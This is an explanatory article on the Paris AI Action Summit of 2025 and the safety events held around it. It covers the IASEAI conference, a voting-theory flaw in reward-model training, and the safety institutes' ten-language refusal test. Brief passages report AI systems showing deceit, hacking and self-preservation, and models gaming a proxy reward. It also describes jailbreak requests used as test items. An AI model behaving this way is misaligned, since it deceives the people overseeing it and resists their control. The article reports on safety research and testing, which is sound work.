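# AI safety side events and counter-programming around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

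## Why AI safety moved to the edge of the Paris summit

The AI Action Summit took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with France and India as co-chairs. It was the third in a series of intergovernmental summits on artificial intelligence that Britain began in 2023. It dealt mainly with investment, access and the uses of AI, whereas the first two had dealt mainly with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers, government institutes, international bodies and campaigners held their own conferences, closed meetings and protests during summit week, from 6 to 11 February. Some of these events were counter-programming, timed to the summit to discuss what its agenda left out or to oppose it.

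### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the guest list to 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that, according to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), called for cooperation on the risks of frontier models, criminal misuse and possible risks to humanity's survival. The hosts also wanted access to companies' models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to open their models further so that governments could help test them before release. Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the goals.

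Britain also used the occasion to set up the first national AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced it in a speech at the Royal Society (2023). Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the Paris summit, explained such testing in simple terms on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said the tester puts a set of questions to a model and checks whether the answers make sense, much as a drug trial can check a medicine without anyone fully understanding how it works. The United States soon set up its own institute inside its standards agency. France announced an equivalent, INESIA, only days before the Paris summit.

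South Korea hosted the second summit, which was smaller, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The request to companies was more specific this time. Sixteen signed voluntary commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and to publish, in time for the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would do so. Japan, South Korea and Canada launched safety institutes. In November 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

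The Bletchley summit had also led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led about a hundred experts in writing it, with the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic cooperation. The report, modelled on the UN's climate assessments, summarises what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the full report came out on 29 January 2025. So two pieces of work from the earlier summits were due in Paris: the finished report and the companies' frameworks.

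### Five tracks instead of one

France dropped "safety" from the summit's name and invited far more people, over 1,000 from more than 100 countries. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets out five tracks, each with its own envoy and working group: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, where the organisers promised to work on cyber security, serious risks from malicious use, the manipulation of information and discrimination, and to take stock of the safety commitments that companies had already made. Loss of human control, a main concern at Bletchley, does not appear in that part of the press kit or among the risks that France listed for EU ministers in the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). That note covers misinformation, bias, citizens' rights,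 malicious use, lack of transparency and the digital divide.

Bouverot had explained the change as early as July 2024, on the podcast. She said the word "safety" directs attention to risks and so tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". Two summits had already produced voluntary commitments, and rather than add more, she wanted to review the existing ones and move towards standards, with companies publishing how they measured up. She also doubted that a discussion of frontier models, or of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), would mean much to citizens around the world. She said the people she met on her travels wanted computing power, data and training. Her argument is a serious one, since by the organisers' count only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none, and Bletchley had done little to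 change that. Bouverot did not dismiss risk, and in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* she called for doing everything possible to mitigate it.

She was also open about an economic motive. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records her telling French members of parliament on 5 February that one clear aim was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Critics had suspected this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had argued the previous July that France was playing down misuse and loss of control to promote its own vision of AI governance, and would have to convince others that it was not just protecting French companies. France's record gave critics grounds for suspicion. During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, it had joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules, amid warnings, as Neuillé notes, that the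 law could be lethal for the French developer Mistral AI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who counts himself part of the AI safety community, accuses Bouverot herself of dismissing existential risk as science fiction. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, he writes that delegates heard this from the opening address onwards. Her reported words are milder. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a Xinhua dispatch, quotes her telling the opening session that it was high time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". *AI Action Summit*, an account of the day by the British trade association techUK, records the same point, along with a line from Marie Curie about understanding in place of fear. She does not mention existential risk in either account. When she used the phrase "science fiction" with the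 members of parliament, she was talking about AI in general, which she said people would come to see as a concrete tool, with advantages and drawbacks, once they had tried it.

Even so, the critics were mostly right about Bouverot's views. In an interview published on 6 February, she said there was no evidence today of a risk that AI would escape human control, and she described the period of the Bletchley summit as something of a science-fiction moment. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the French government's AI commission, which she had co-chaired, had called existential risks from powerful systems hypothetical. Banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction" hung in the main hall of the Grand Palais, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for RUSI.

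### The final statement and the two refusals

The summit ended with a declaration, which the French presidency issued on 11 February as the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025). The signatories affirmed six priorities, which the Prime Minister of Canada has published in English. They wanted to:

- make AI accessible, so as to reduce digital divides;
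- ensure that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encourage good effects on work;
- make AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthen international cooperation on governance.

Safety appears in the declaration as one of seven adjectives in a list. CSIS found few concrete actions in the document, and none of those it singles out concerns the dangers of frontier models. They are a platform for public interest AI, further work on environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study jobs.

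CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, that signed the summit declaration, compared with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul. The United States and Britain declined to sign. A British spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. According to press reports, the United States objected to its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its language on inclusion, diversity and the environment. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance as having told the other leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety".

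Of the two refusals to sign, only the British one had any bearing on safety, and Britain explained it in terms of national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in the *Times* that Washington had insisted on a text without any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report is correct, the organisers gave safety little space partly because they hoped the United States would sign, although they kept their language on sustainability and the United States still refused.

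### How an event became official

Before the Bletchley summit, a communications firm and its partners organised the AI Fringe, with events in London and several other British cities. Donelan, the responsible minister, spoke there and thanked them for organising it (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*). The Paris fringe was larger. The usual figure is about 100 events, but the counts cover different periods. Stanford HAI gives nearly 100 worldwide from 6 to 11 February, CSIS around 100 over some ten days, and the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) more than 100 on 11 February alone.

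Organisers had to apply for official side-event status under the AI Action Summit team's charter, and a committee of team members reviewed each application. The event had to fit the summit's themes, take place in or near Paris on 11 February and be free of charge. Organisers bore all the costs, could expect no help from the French government and had to send the team a paper on the results afterwards. In return, they could use the summit's logo. Organisers of evening events could apply for a separate programme that ran from 6 to 11 February, and those of business events for a Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus. Official status had some value as advertising. Public AI Network, for example, announced its *Public AI Congress*, a gathering of people who build AI for public use, as an official side event.

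Organisers who signed the charter agreed to promote the summit and its objectives, and the team could withdraw recognition from those who broke it. A group that thought the objectives wrong could hardly sign. Many other events stood outside the charter for more mundane reasons, since a daytime conference on 6, 7 or 9 February did not qualify, whatever its subject. Independent events therefore ranged from friendly gatherings, some with senior officials as speakers, to a counter-summit whose organisers rejected the official summit entirely.

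The official week also covered more than the charter did. It opened with a scientific conference, AI, Science and Society, at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February. Experts there debated AI's threats as well as its promise, according to *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025), an AFP report in Dawn. At the conference, the OECD and the British safety institute held a panel on thresholds for frontier AI, the levels of risk or capability at which a developer or government should act.

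### Was safety pushed out?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that discussions of risk in Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised" is too strong for summit week as a whole. Besides the thresholds panel, the organisers' programme included a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security experts were to work through cyber crises involving AI. The European Commission announced a panel on trustworthy AI governance with an update on the EU's codes of practice. Campos and Touzet, critics of the summit's agenda, thought early drafts of those codes were promising on frontier risk. John McDermid, a British safety engineer who took part, describes safety as a theme running through five days of events (McDermid 2025, *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*).

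The charge holds up much better inside the Grand Palais, where the fairest test is the treatment of two items left over from Seoul, Bengio's report and the companies' frameworks. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, the trust track's declared aim was to build trust on an objective scientific consensus about safety and security. Bengio's report was the nearest thing to such a consensus, but by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account its discussion took place in a back room. Many of the companies had published their frameworks as agreed, but according to CSIS, none presented its framework at the summit, and the firms used the stage to show new products. Participants hastily arranged presentations on the frameworks and on emerging security threats in hotels around the city. The organisers had said that they would take stock of these commitments, so on this point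 they fell short of their own plan as well as their critics' wishes.

Most of these witnesses wanted more attention to frontier risk and were disappointed, which is a reason for some caution about their accounts. CSIS had less at stake and came to a similar view, that motivated specialists continued to discuss safety but far from the centre of attention.

### The calendar

The main venue for discussing AI risk was the OECD's headquarters, a short distance from the Grand Palais. Most of the dates below come from the OECD's published calendar of its activities around the summit.

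| Date (February 2025) | Event | Place | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a non-profit | OECD headquarters | Free, with livestream |
| 7, morning | Panel on thresholds for frontier AI | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | In person |
| 7, late morning | Launch of the OECD's reporting framework for AI companies | OECD headquarters | Livestream |
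| 9, afternoon and evening | AI Safety Connect, on technical safety work and international governance | Paris | By invitation |
| 9 | Paris AI Security Forum | Paris | By invitation |
| 10–11 | The Paris summit | Grand Palais | By invitation |
| 11, afternoon | Meeting on standards and risk management for advanced AI | OECD headquarters | By invitation |

The Network also met in Paris, and a Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes made its first public appearance there. The French counter-summit took place in the city too, as did street protests against the race to build more powerful AI.

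## The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new non-profit, held its first conference at OECD headquarters on 6 and 7 February 2025. It wanted to present the risks of advanced AI to governments just before the summit.

### A young association and its main backers

IASEAI traces its origins to the Bletchley summit. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian body that later became an affiliate, cooperation on AI governance had lost momentum after that meeting, and the founders wanted a worldwide civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired a steering committee that first met in May 2024. The association became a legal entity in November, less than three months before its conference.

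Russell is the association's president and sits on its board with Amir Banifatemi, a technology executive. The steering committee is better known. Its 14 members, as listed in doc.surf's online reference entry *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, include Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report; two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing; the heads of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Endowment; and employees of Microsoft and IBM. Nobody on the list holds government office. Several members also spoke at the conference, including Bengio, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the physicist Max Tegmark.

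Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and funds the association. The institute's grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), lists a recommended amount of $1.85 million for general support. It was published on 1 February, five days before the conference opened. So the president of a major funder helped to steer the association and gave one of the conference's main talks. This is common among small non-profits, but it matters when reading the institute's newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*, which describes the conference as the largest global gathering yet on AI safety and ethics.

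The OECD listed the conference among its activities for the week and described itself as the host. It did not say why it hosted the event, but the two bodies' interests clearly overlapped, since the OECD was launching a reporting framework for AI companies that week. Hosting by the OECD gave IASEAI the use of an intergovernmental body's conference centre in Paris around the time of the summit.

Anyone could watch the conference online. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, the organisers invited people to attend in person based on a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster.

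### The case for alarm

Russell opened by saying that humanity could have a future with safe and ethical AI or one with no AI at all, but was pursuing a third option. *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, by an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, also reports his analogy for the danger: the whole human race is about to board an aeroplane that has to stay in the air for ever, and there are no safety standards for it.

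In this comparison, everyone is on board a single flight that never lands, so the engineers have to get the aeroplane right before take-off. After an ordinary crash, regulators can ground the fleet, find the fault and let the other aircraft fly again. Sceptics would reply that Russell is assuming the point in dispute, that a failure of AI could be both total and irreversible. Russell also exaggerated the lack of standards. The EU's AI Act was already law, although its obligations for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

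Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, spoke by video link about whether AI understands anything. His argument is set out in *The path to safe, ethical AI*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which has Hinton on its advisory board. He began with two traditions in AI research, one that treats intelligence as reasoning by fixed rules and another that sees it as emerging from learning, as in the brain. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, belong to the second. In Hinton's account, they represent words as something like flexible Lego blocks, which change shape to fit the words around them, rather than storing sentences. He thinks people understand language in much the same way.

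Critics call language models glorified auto-complete and point out that the models make things up. Hinton answered that human memory works like this too, since people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, often getting details wrong while keeping the general meaning.

Hinton then said that people can pass knowledge to one another only slowly, whereas copies of an AI model can share what they have learned by exchanging trillions of bits. If intelligence consists of learning and sharing knowledge, he said, AI will overtake people, which he called a "very scary conclusion". He compared the dispute over whether AI understands to the early arguments about climate change, and urged scientists to settle it because people will misjudge what AI can do until they agree.

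The part about sharing is the stronger half of Hinton's talk, and it does not depend on the other half, since copies of a model could pool what they learn whether or not anyone calls it understanding. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors in Australia who was in the audience, thought the question of understanding was a distraction. He wrote afterwards that AI systems had already shown deceit, hacking and efforts to preserve themselves, and that such behaviour can hurt people whether or not it is evidence of intelligence. Salmon's position is more useful to a government deciding what to regulate, because the government would not have to wait for scientists to agree on what understanding is.

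Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the conference that "there is a clear technical path to misalignment", in which an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intended. In the usual account, developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable substitute, such as people's ratings. A capable system may then learn to do well on the substitute in ways that nobody wanted. Many people know misalignment from a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and converts everything within reach into them. Forrester's analyst found that people in the AI world tend to discount this as science fiction.

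Dragan's claim carries some weight because her employer builds frontier AI and has little to gain from frightening its customers. Forrester's analyst went further than Dragan's reported words support, calling misalignment inevitable and an existential threat to businesses today, and recommended Forrester's own approach to avoiding it.

### How a standard method can overrule a unanimous vote

The computer scientist Evi Micha spoke on the second day about one such substitute. Her result, which is proved mathematically, concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Because people disagree, building the reward model amounts to holding an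 election among them, although developers seldom think of it that way.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2024) borrows two tests from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks one answer above another, the final ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to return a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

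The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer x to answer y depends on the scores r(x) and r(y):

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of about 2.2 points means a 90 per cent chance. The developer picks the scores that make the collected comparisons most likely.

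A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so Ge and colleagues assume that it represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and scores the answer by a weighted sum of them. The problem arises because the developer can choose the weights but cannot set each answer's score separately.

A small example shows how. It takes the three answers that begin Ge and colleagues' proof, a, b and c, and adds a fourth, c′, which is almost identical to c. Nine of ten voters rank the answers a, b, c′, c, from best to worst, and the tenth ranks them c′, c, b, a. All ten put c′ above c, but the tenth disagrees with the others about every other pair.

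| Answer | Features | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with the Bradley-Terry-Luce weights (1.29, 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | 3.0 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 1.7 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | −0.0085 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Weights of 1 and 2 give exactly the ranking that nine of the ten voters wanted, so the reward model can satisfy both the majority and the unanimous preference. The Bradley-Terry-Luce method instead chooses weights of about 1.29 and 0.44, which rank c above c′ and violate both preferences.

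The first weight is the gap in score between a and b, and the sum of the two weights is the gap between b and c. Answer c′ beats c only if the second weight is larger than the first, so b must lead c by more than twice as much as a leads b. The other comparisons work against this. The voters split nine to one on each of them, so a gap of about 2.2 points would fit each one best. The gaps can't all be that size, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, so the method produces gaps of about 1.3 and 1.7.

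All ten voters prefer c′ to c, but their votes have too little effect to change this compromise. The method penalises each wrong prediction according to the size of the gap in scores, and two answers with nearly the same features always have nearly the same score. Ranking c′ and c the wrong way round therefore gives a penalty of about 0.697 per voter, compared with 0.693 for a tie.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general proof as using the same device, a pair of answers separated by a vanishingly small difference. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry-Luce and every other method that minimises a penalty of a broad mathematical type, including most methods in ordinary use. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the published proof, but the result still holds after correcting it.

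How a model ranks two answers can matter even when their features are nearly identical. Two pieces of medical advice that differ in one digit of a dose may have almost the same features in a reward model, but every reader would care which one the chatbot gave.

A more serious objection is that real reward models are large neural networks whose scores are not simple weighted sums. Ge and colleagues reply that such a network can be treated as a fixed description of each answer followed by a weighted sum, which is true if the description stays fixed while the developer fits the weights. Bradley-Terry-Luce does respect unanimous preferences when the scores are unrestricted. In 2026 work summarised by Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy found that formulas somewhat more flexible than weighted sums still fail both tests, but that unanimity survives if the comparisons are spread evenly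 over the possible differences between answers. How often the failure occurs in practice therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

The paper also proposes a replacement, called Leximax Copeland subject to PO. It fills the final ranking from the top, trying the answers in order of how many head-to-head majority votes they win. It accepts an answer for a place only if some set of weights could put it there without overruling a unanimous preference. This method passes both tests if a weighted sum could produce every voter's own ranking, but real people's rankings may not meet this condition. Nasipuri and colleagues drop the condition and look for weights that break as few of the voters' shared preferences as possible. On a set of real human judgements, their method produced 16 per cent fewer violations than Bradley-Terry-Luce with the same kind of weighted sum.

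Micha's paper had been public since May 2024, so the conference deserves no credit for the result, but including it in the programme was a good decision. Listeners who thought Russell's aeroplane far-fetched could check the paper's arithmetic and would find a fault in a method that developers already use.

### What the speakers wanted done

The speakers on existential risk appeared alongside many people who study the harms AI does now. The two groups have often been at odds, each suspecting the other of distracting from the real problem. In Paris they agreed on more than one might have expected. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), an attendee's detailed notes, records Bengio describing how his first encounter with ChatGPT convinced him that AI without strict limits could get out of control. He argued for "tool AI", constrained systems that help people with particular tasks, over artificial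 general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most things. Tegmark agreed and wanted inspectors to examine frontier models before release, as the American drug regulator examines medicines.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, comes from the other tradition, but her conclusion was at least as strict: "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed."

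Not everybody's subject fitted under this heading. Crawford spoke about the environment and warned that more efficient AI can end up using more resources in total, because people then use more of it. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, described becoming a target after her data-driven reporting. Derek Leben, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed combining several measures of fairness in an order of priority drawn from the philosopher John Rawls. Researchers at the poster session showed work on manipulative chatbot design and on whether AI agents can share a limited resource without exhausting it. (Most could not.)

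The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that markets often fail to turn self-interest into public benefit, so there is no reason to expect companies whose interests differ from society's, if left to themselves, to build AI that serves society. He thought regulation was necessary but was pessimistic about it because it would always be imperfect.

Benjamin Hilton of the British AI Safety Institute made a more practical proposal, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Other high-risk industries already rely on safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. They would also supply some of what Russell said his aeroplane lacked.

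Hadfield spoke on a panel about foresight with Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, Toby Ord of Oxford, and Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Ord said that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves serious attention. Kolter cautioned against comparing AI, which has many good uses, with technologies that only destroy. Hadfield accepted that nobody yet knows what limits and standards to impose, but she said governments could start building the legal and regulatory systems they would need to act once they did know. She thought they should be as inventive about this as engineers are about technology.

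Hadfield's argument was the one at the conference best suited to the people who would fill the Grand Palais three days later. Someone who shared Bouverot's doubts about loss of control could still accept it, just as a town with no recent fires still pays for a fire brigade. But "capacity" can mean anything from a new regulator with inspection powers to a few more civil servants, so a government could claim to be building it while doing very little.

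### The ten-point call to action

On 7 February the association issued a ten-point call to action, addressed to lawmakers, academics and the public. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, it drew on the research and discussions of the two-day conference. The institute mentions three of the demands: recognising the significance of new developments in AI, preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increasing public funding for research. The association also called for global cooperation and binding safety standards.

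The Future of Life Institute called the statement "tangible", which is generous, at least for these five demands as summarised. Nobody can check whether lawmakers have recognised the significance of something. Preventing disruption is an aim with no institution responsible for it and no way to tell success from luck. Global cooperation is at least a task for governments, but almost any international meeting would count, and the summit declaration promised stronger cooperation on governance a few days later.

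The demand for more public research funding is easier to check, because governments would have to pay and their budgets are open to inspection. But it specifies no sum or date, so even a trivial increase would meet it. The demand for binding standards comes closest to being testable, because anyone can check whether a legislature has passed a law requiring developers to meet a standard. It is also the demand furthest from anything in the summit's declaration.

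In his closing remarks, Russell said that AI would probably be the biggest event in human history and that the world had to make sure it was not the last. He added that the cooperative spirit of the summit series gave him hope.

### Who was in the room

*IASEAI '25* (2025), by a delegate from the Center for AI Policy, an American group that lobbies for AI safety laws, found that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". The delegate argued that discussion of safety had to include people who object to regulation on grounds of competitiveness or national security, not only those who already agree it is needed. The finding is credible because a campaigner for AI safety had no motive to play down the event's reach. The admission procedure probably contributed to the narrow audience, since a civil servant or executive who thought the risks exaggerated was unlikely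 to write a statement of interest to hear about them.

Forrester's analyst noted that academics, governments and the leading AI vendors had come, but the businesses that buy and use AI were "conspicuously absent". The analyst thought this a missed opportunity, because those customers could make safety a condition of purchase. Forrester advises such companies and naturally thinks them important, but they do have this leverage, and few of the remedies on the programme made use of it.

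Few of the speakers represented governments. The OECD's advance notice listed its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, as a speaker. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, took part in the conference and names Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, among the keynote speakers. It says he discussed international efforts to regulate AI. Hilton worked for the British government as a technical specialist. Cormann and Gill were senior, but they served organisations that act on the instructions of member states, and neither could commit a country to anything.

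Unlike most of the other speakers, Cormann was scheduled to attend the summit's high-level roundtable on trust and its plenary session with heads of state the following week, so he could raise arguments from the conference there.

Less is known about officials in the audience. SCTY and the Schwartz Reisman Institute both list government among the groups attending, but neither names anyone who came only to listen. The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, and a Japanese vice-minister were due in the building on 7 February for the launch of the OECD's reporting framework, rather than for the conference. Total attendance is also unclear. The CDAC Network mentions thousands of participants, probably including those watching online.

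Salmon is a good example of someone who came, listened and then tried to reach a wider public. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* reprints the article that he wrote for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. He believes that governments and the public disregard AI safety because they hold on to five comforting ideas:

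- AGI belongs to science fiction.
- Only AGI is worth worrying about, and today's systems are not.
- Today's systems are too stupid to be hard to control.
- Regulation alone will make AI safe.
- The danger lies in the technology itself, and not in how people, organisations and machines interact.

The first three describe attitudes common at the summit. The last two fit Salmon's argument less well. Vice President Vance, who came to Paris to criticize excessive regulation, did not think regulation would be enough. That mistake is more likely among people who want AI laws, many of whom had attended the conference with Salmon the week before. His field, human factors, studies accidents as failures of whole systems of people, procedures and equipment, and he wanted AI safety to include training, incident reporting and research as well as law. His advice was useful for the conference as well as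 for the governments that had stayed away.

### The second conference, at UNESCO

IASEAI met again in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, this time at UNESCO's headquarters. The AI summit was in India that month, and Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that Russell used an appearance in New Delhi to invite people to the Paris conference. In 2025 officials could attend both events in one trip to Paris, but in 2026 the association had to attract people without a summit in the same city.

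Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) counts more than 800 researchers from 65 countries at the conference and calls it the most important AI governance meeting of the year. That is hard to accept, since governments made so little impression there. The Gentle Light's *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, a summary of press coverage, notes that the United States sent no meaningful delegation. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel of academics and civil-society groups, who presented an index of AI and human rights and another that rates countries on AI and democratic values.

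The topics had changed with the technology. Participants discussed the shift from chatbots to agents that act on their own, and how AI-generated material undermines evidence. Among the remedies, they paid particular attention to independent oversight and verification. *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (Werner, 2026) announced a full-day workshop on who watches the watchers, with a speaker from BABL AI. This focus was narrower than the previous year's call to action, and closer to something a government or company could adopt.

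The clearest change was that AAAI Press, the publishing arm of the main American association of AI researchers, took on the proceedings, with peer-reviewed papers of up to ten pages. Formal proceedings leave a permanent record and make a conference worth attending for young researchers, who need publications, but they do little to attract ministers.

The association has also grown outside its conferences. According to the CDAC Network, it has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organisations in industry, universities, civil society and policy. A council now develops its policies, and one of the council's working groups deals with people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them. The Future of Life Institute has continued to fund the association. Its July 2026 grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), recommended $1.95 million,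 slightly more than before and again for general support.

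## The safety institutes' joint test in ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an association of government bodies that test AI models, met in Paris during the summit and published a short report on a joint experiment. The experiment tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in nine other languages, and whether one AI model can reliably grade another's answers.

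### What the Network had promised

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at the Seoul summit, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It started work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The American institute was the first chair. In the Network's *Mission Statement*, the members pledged to "drive technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In practice this means agreeing on methods so that the institutes can understand each other's results.

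NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute, announced at the launch that members would discuss a roadmap towards the Paris summit. The European Commission said one group of members would refine principles on the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings, for discussion in Paris. Another would work on testing, eventually aiming to make the institutes' tests complement one another. The institutes brought a prototype joint test, run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to the November meeting. The Paris exercise was the second joint test and used different models.

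All of these promises concerned method, and none committed a member to approving or blocking any model.

### A meeting without its chair

The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) is marked "February 11-12, 2025" and "Paris, France" but does not describe a meeting. The Australian government's account of the summit, *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, confirms that the Network held its second meeting and that Australia attended. The printed dates are probably those of the meeting, because Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, had already announced the report on 10 February, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

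Teo, a minister, presented the joint safety testing on a panel in the summit's official programme, but she had few findings to offer. The report released in Paris describes methods and lessons but gives no safety score for any model or language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a much longer account, contains the figures.

The American institute chaired the Network but probably missed the meeting. Three days before the summit, *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (Reuters, 2025) cited people close to Washington's plans as saying that the administration had cancelled the institute representatives' trips. The institute did not immediately comment. American staff had still helped with the experiment, since the Network credits the United States with input on the cyber security tests,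 but Vij and colleagues do not list it among the participants in the language tests.

### How the test worked

Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so a model may learn to refuse a request in English but not the same request in Telugu. The institutes put the same requests to two models in ten languages and compared the answers.

The institutes tested Mistral Large, from Mistral AI, and Gemma 2 (27B), from Google. Both are open-weight, so outsiders can download and run them. Neither was among the most capable models of early 2025, so the test was practice for later work on frontier AI. Vij and colleagues describe both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but the open version of Mistral Large has 123 billion. They report results for "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which.

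The requests came from three existing collections:

- 400 from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 each on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime;
- 48 from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese collection, on private and sensitive information;
- 251 from Meta's CyberSecEval, on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards.

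That makes 699 requests in five categories of harm. Some were innocent, to see how the models handled ordinary questions as well.

Native speakers checked the translations, many of which began as machine translations. Translating 699 requests into nine languages would give 6,291 translations, which fits the institutes' figure of over 6,000 new translations, although Canada's team translated only 148 requests into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi. Translation could change what a request meant. One request asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds harmless, so a model that helped with it had not necessarily failed.

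Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. A third AI model then graded whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm, and separately whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer need not be a refusal, since a model can suggest a legal alternative instead. People from the institutes also graded the answers, with each institute taking between one and three languages. Where they disagreed with the AI grader, the human grade counted.

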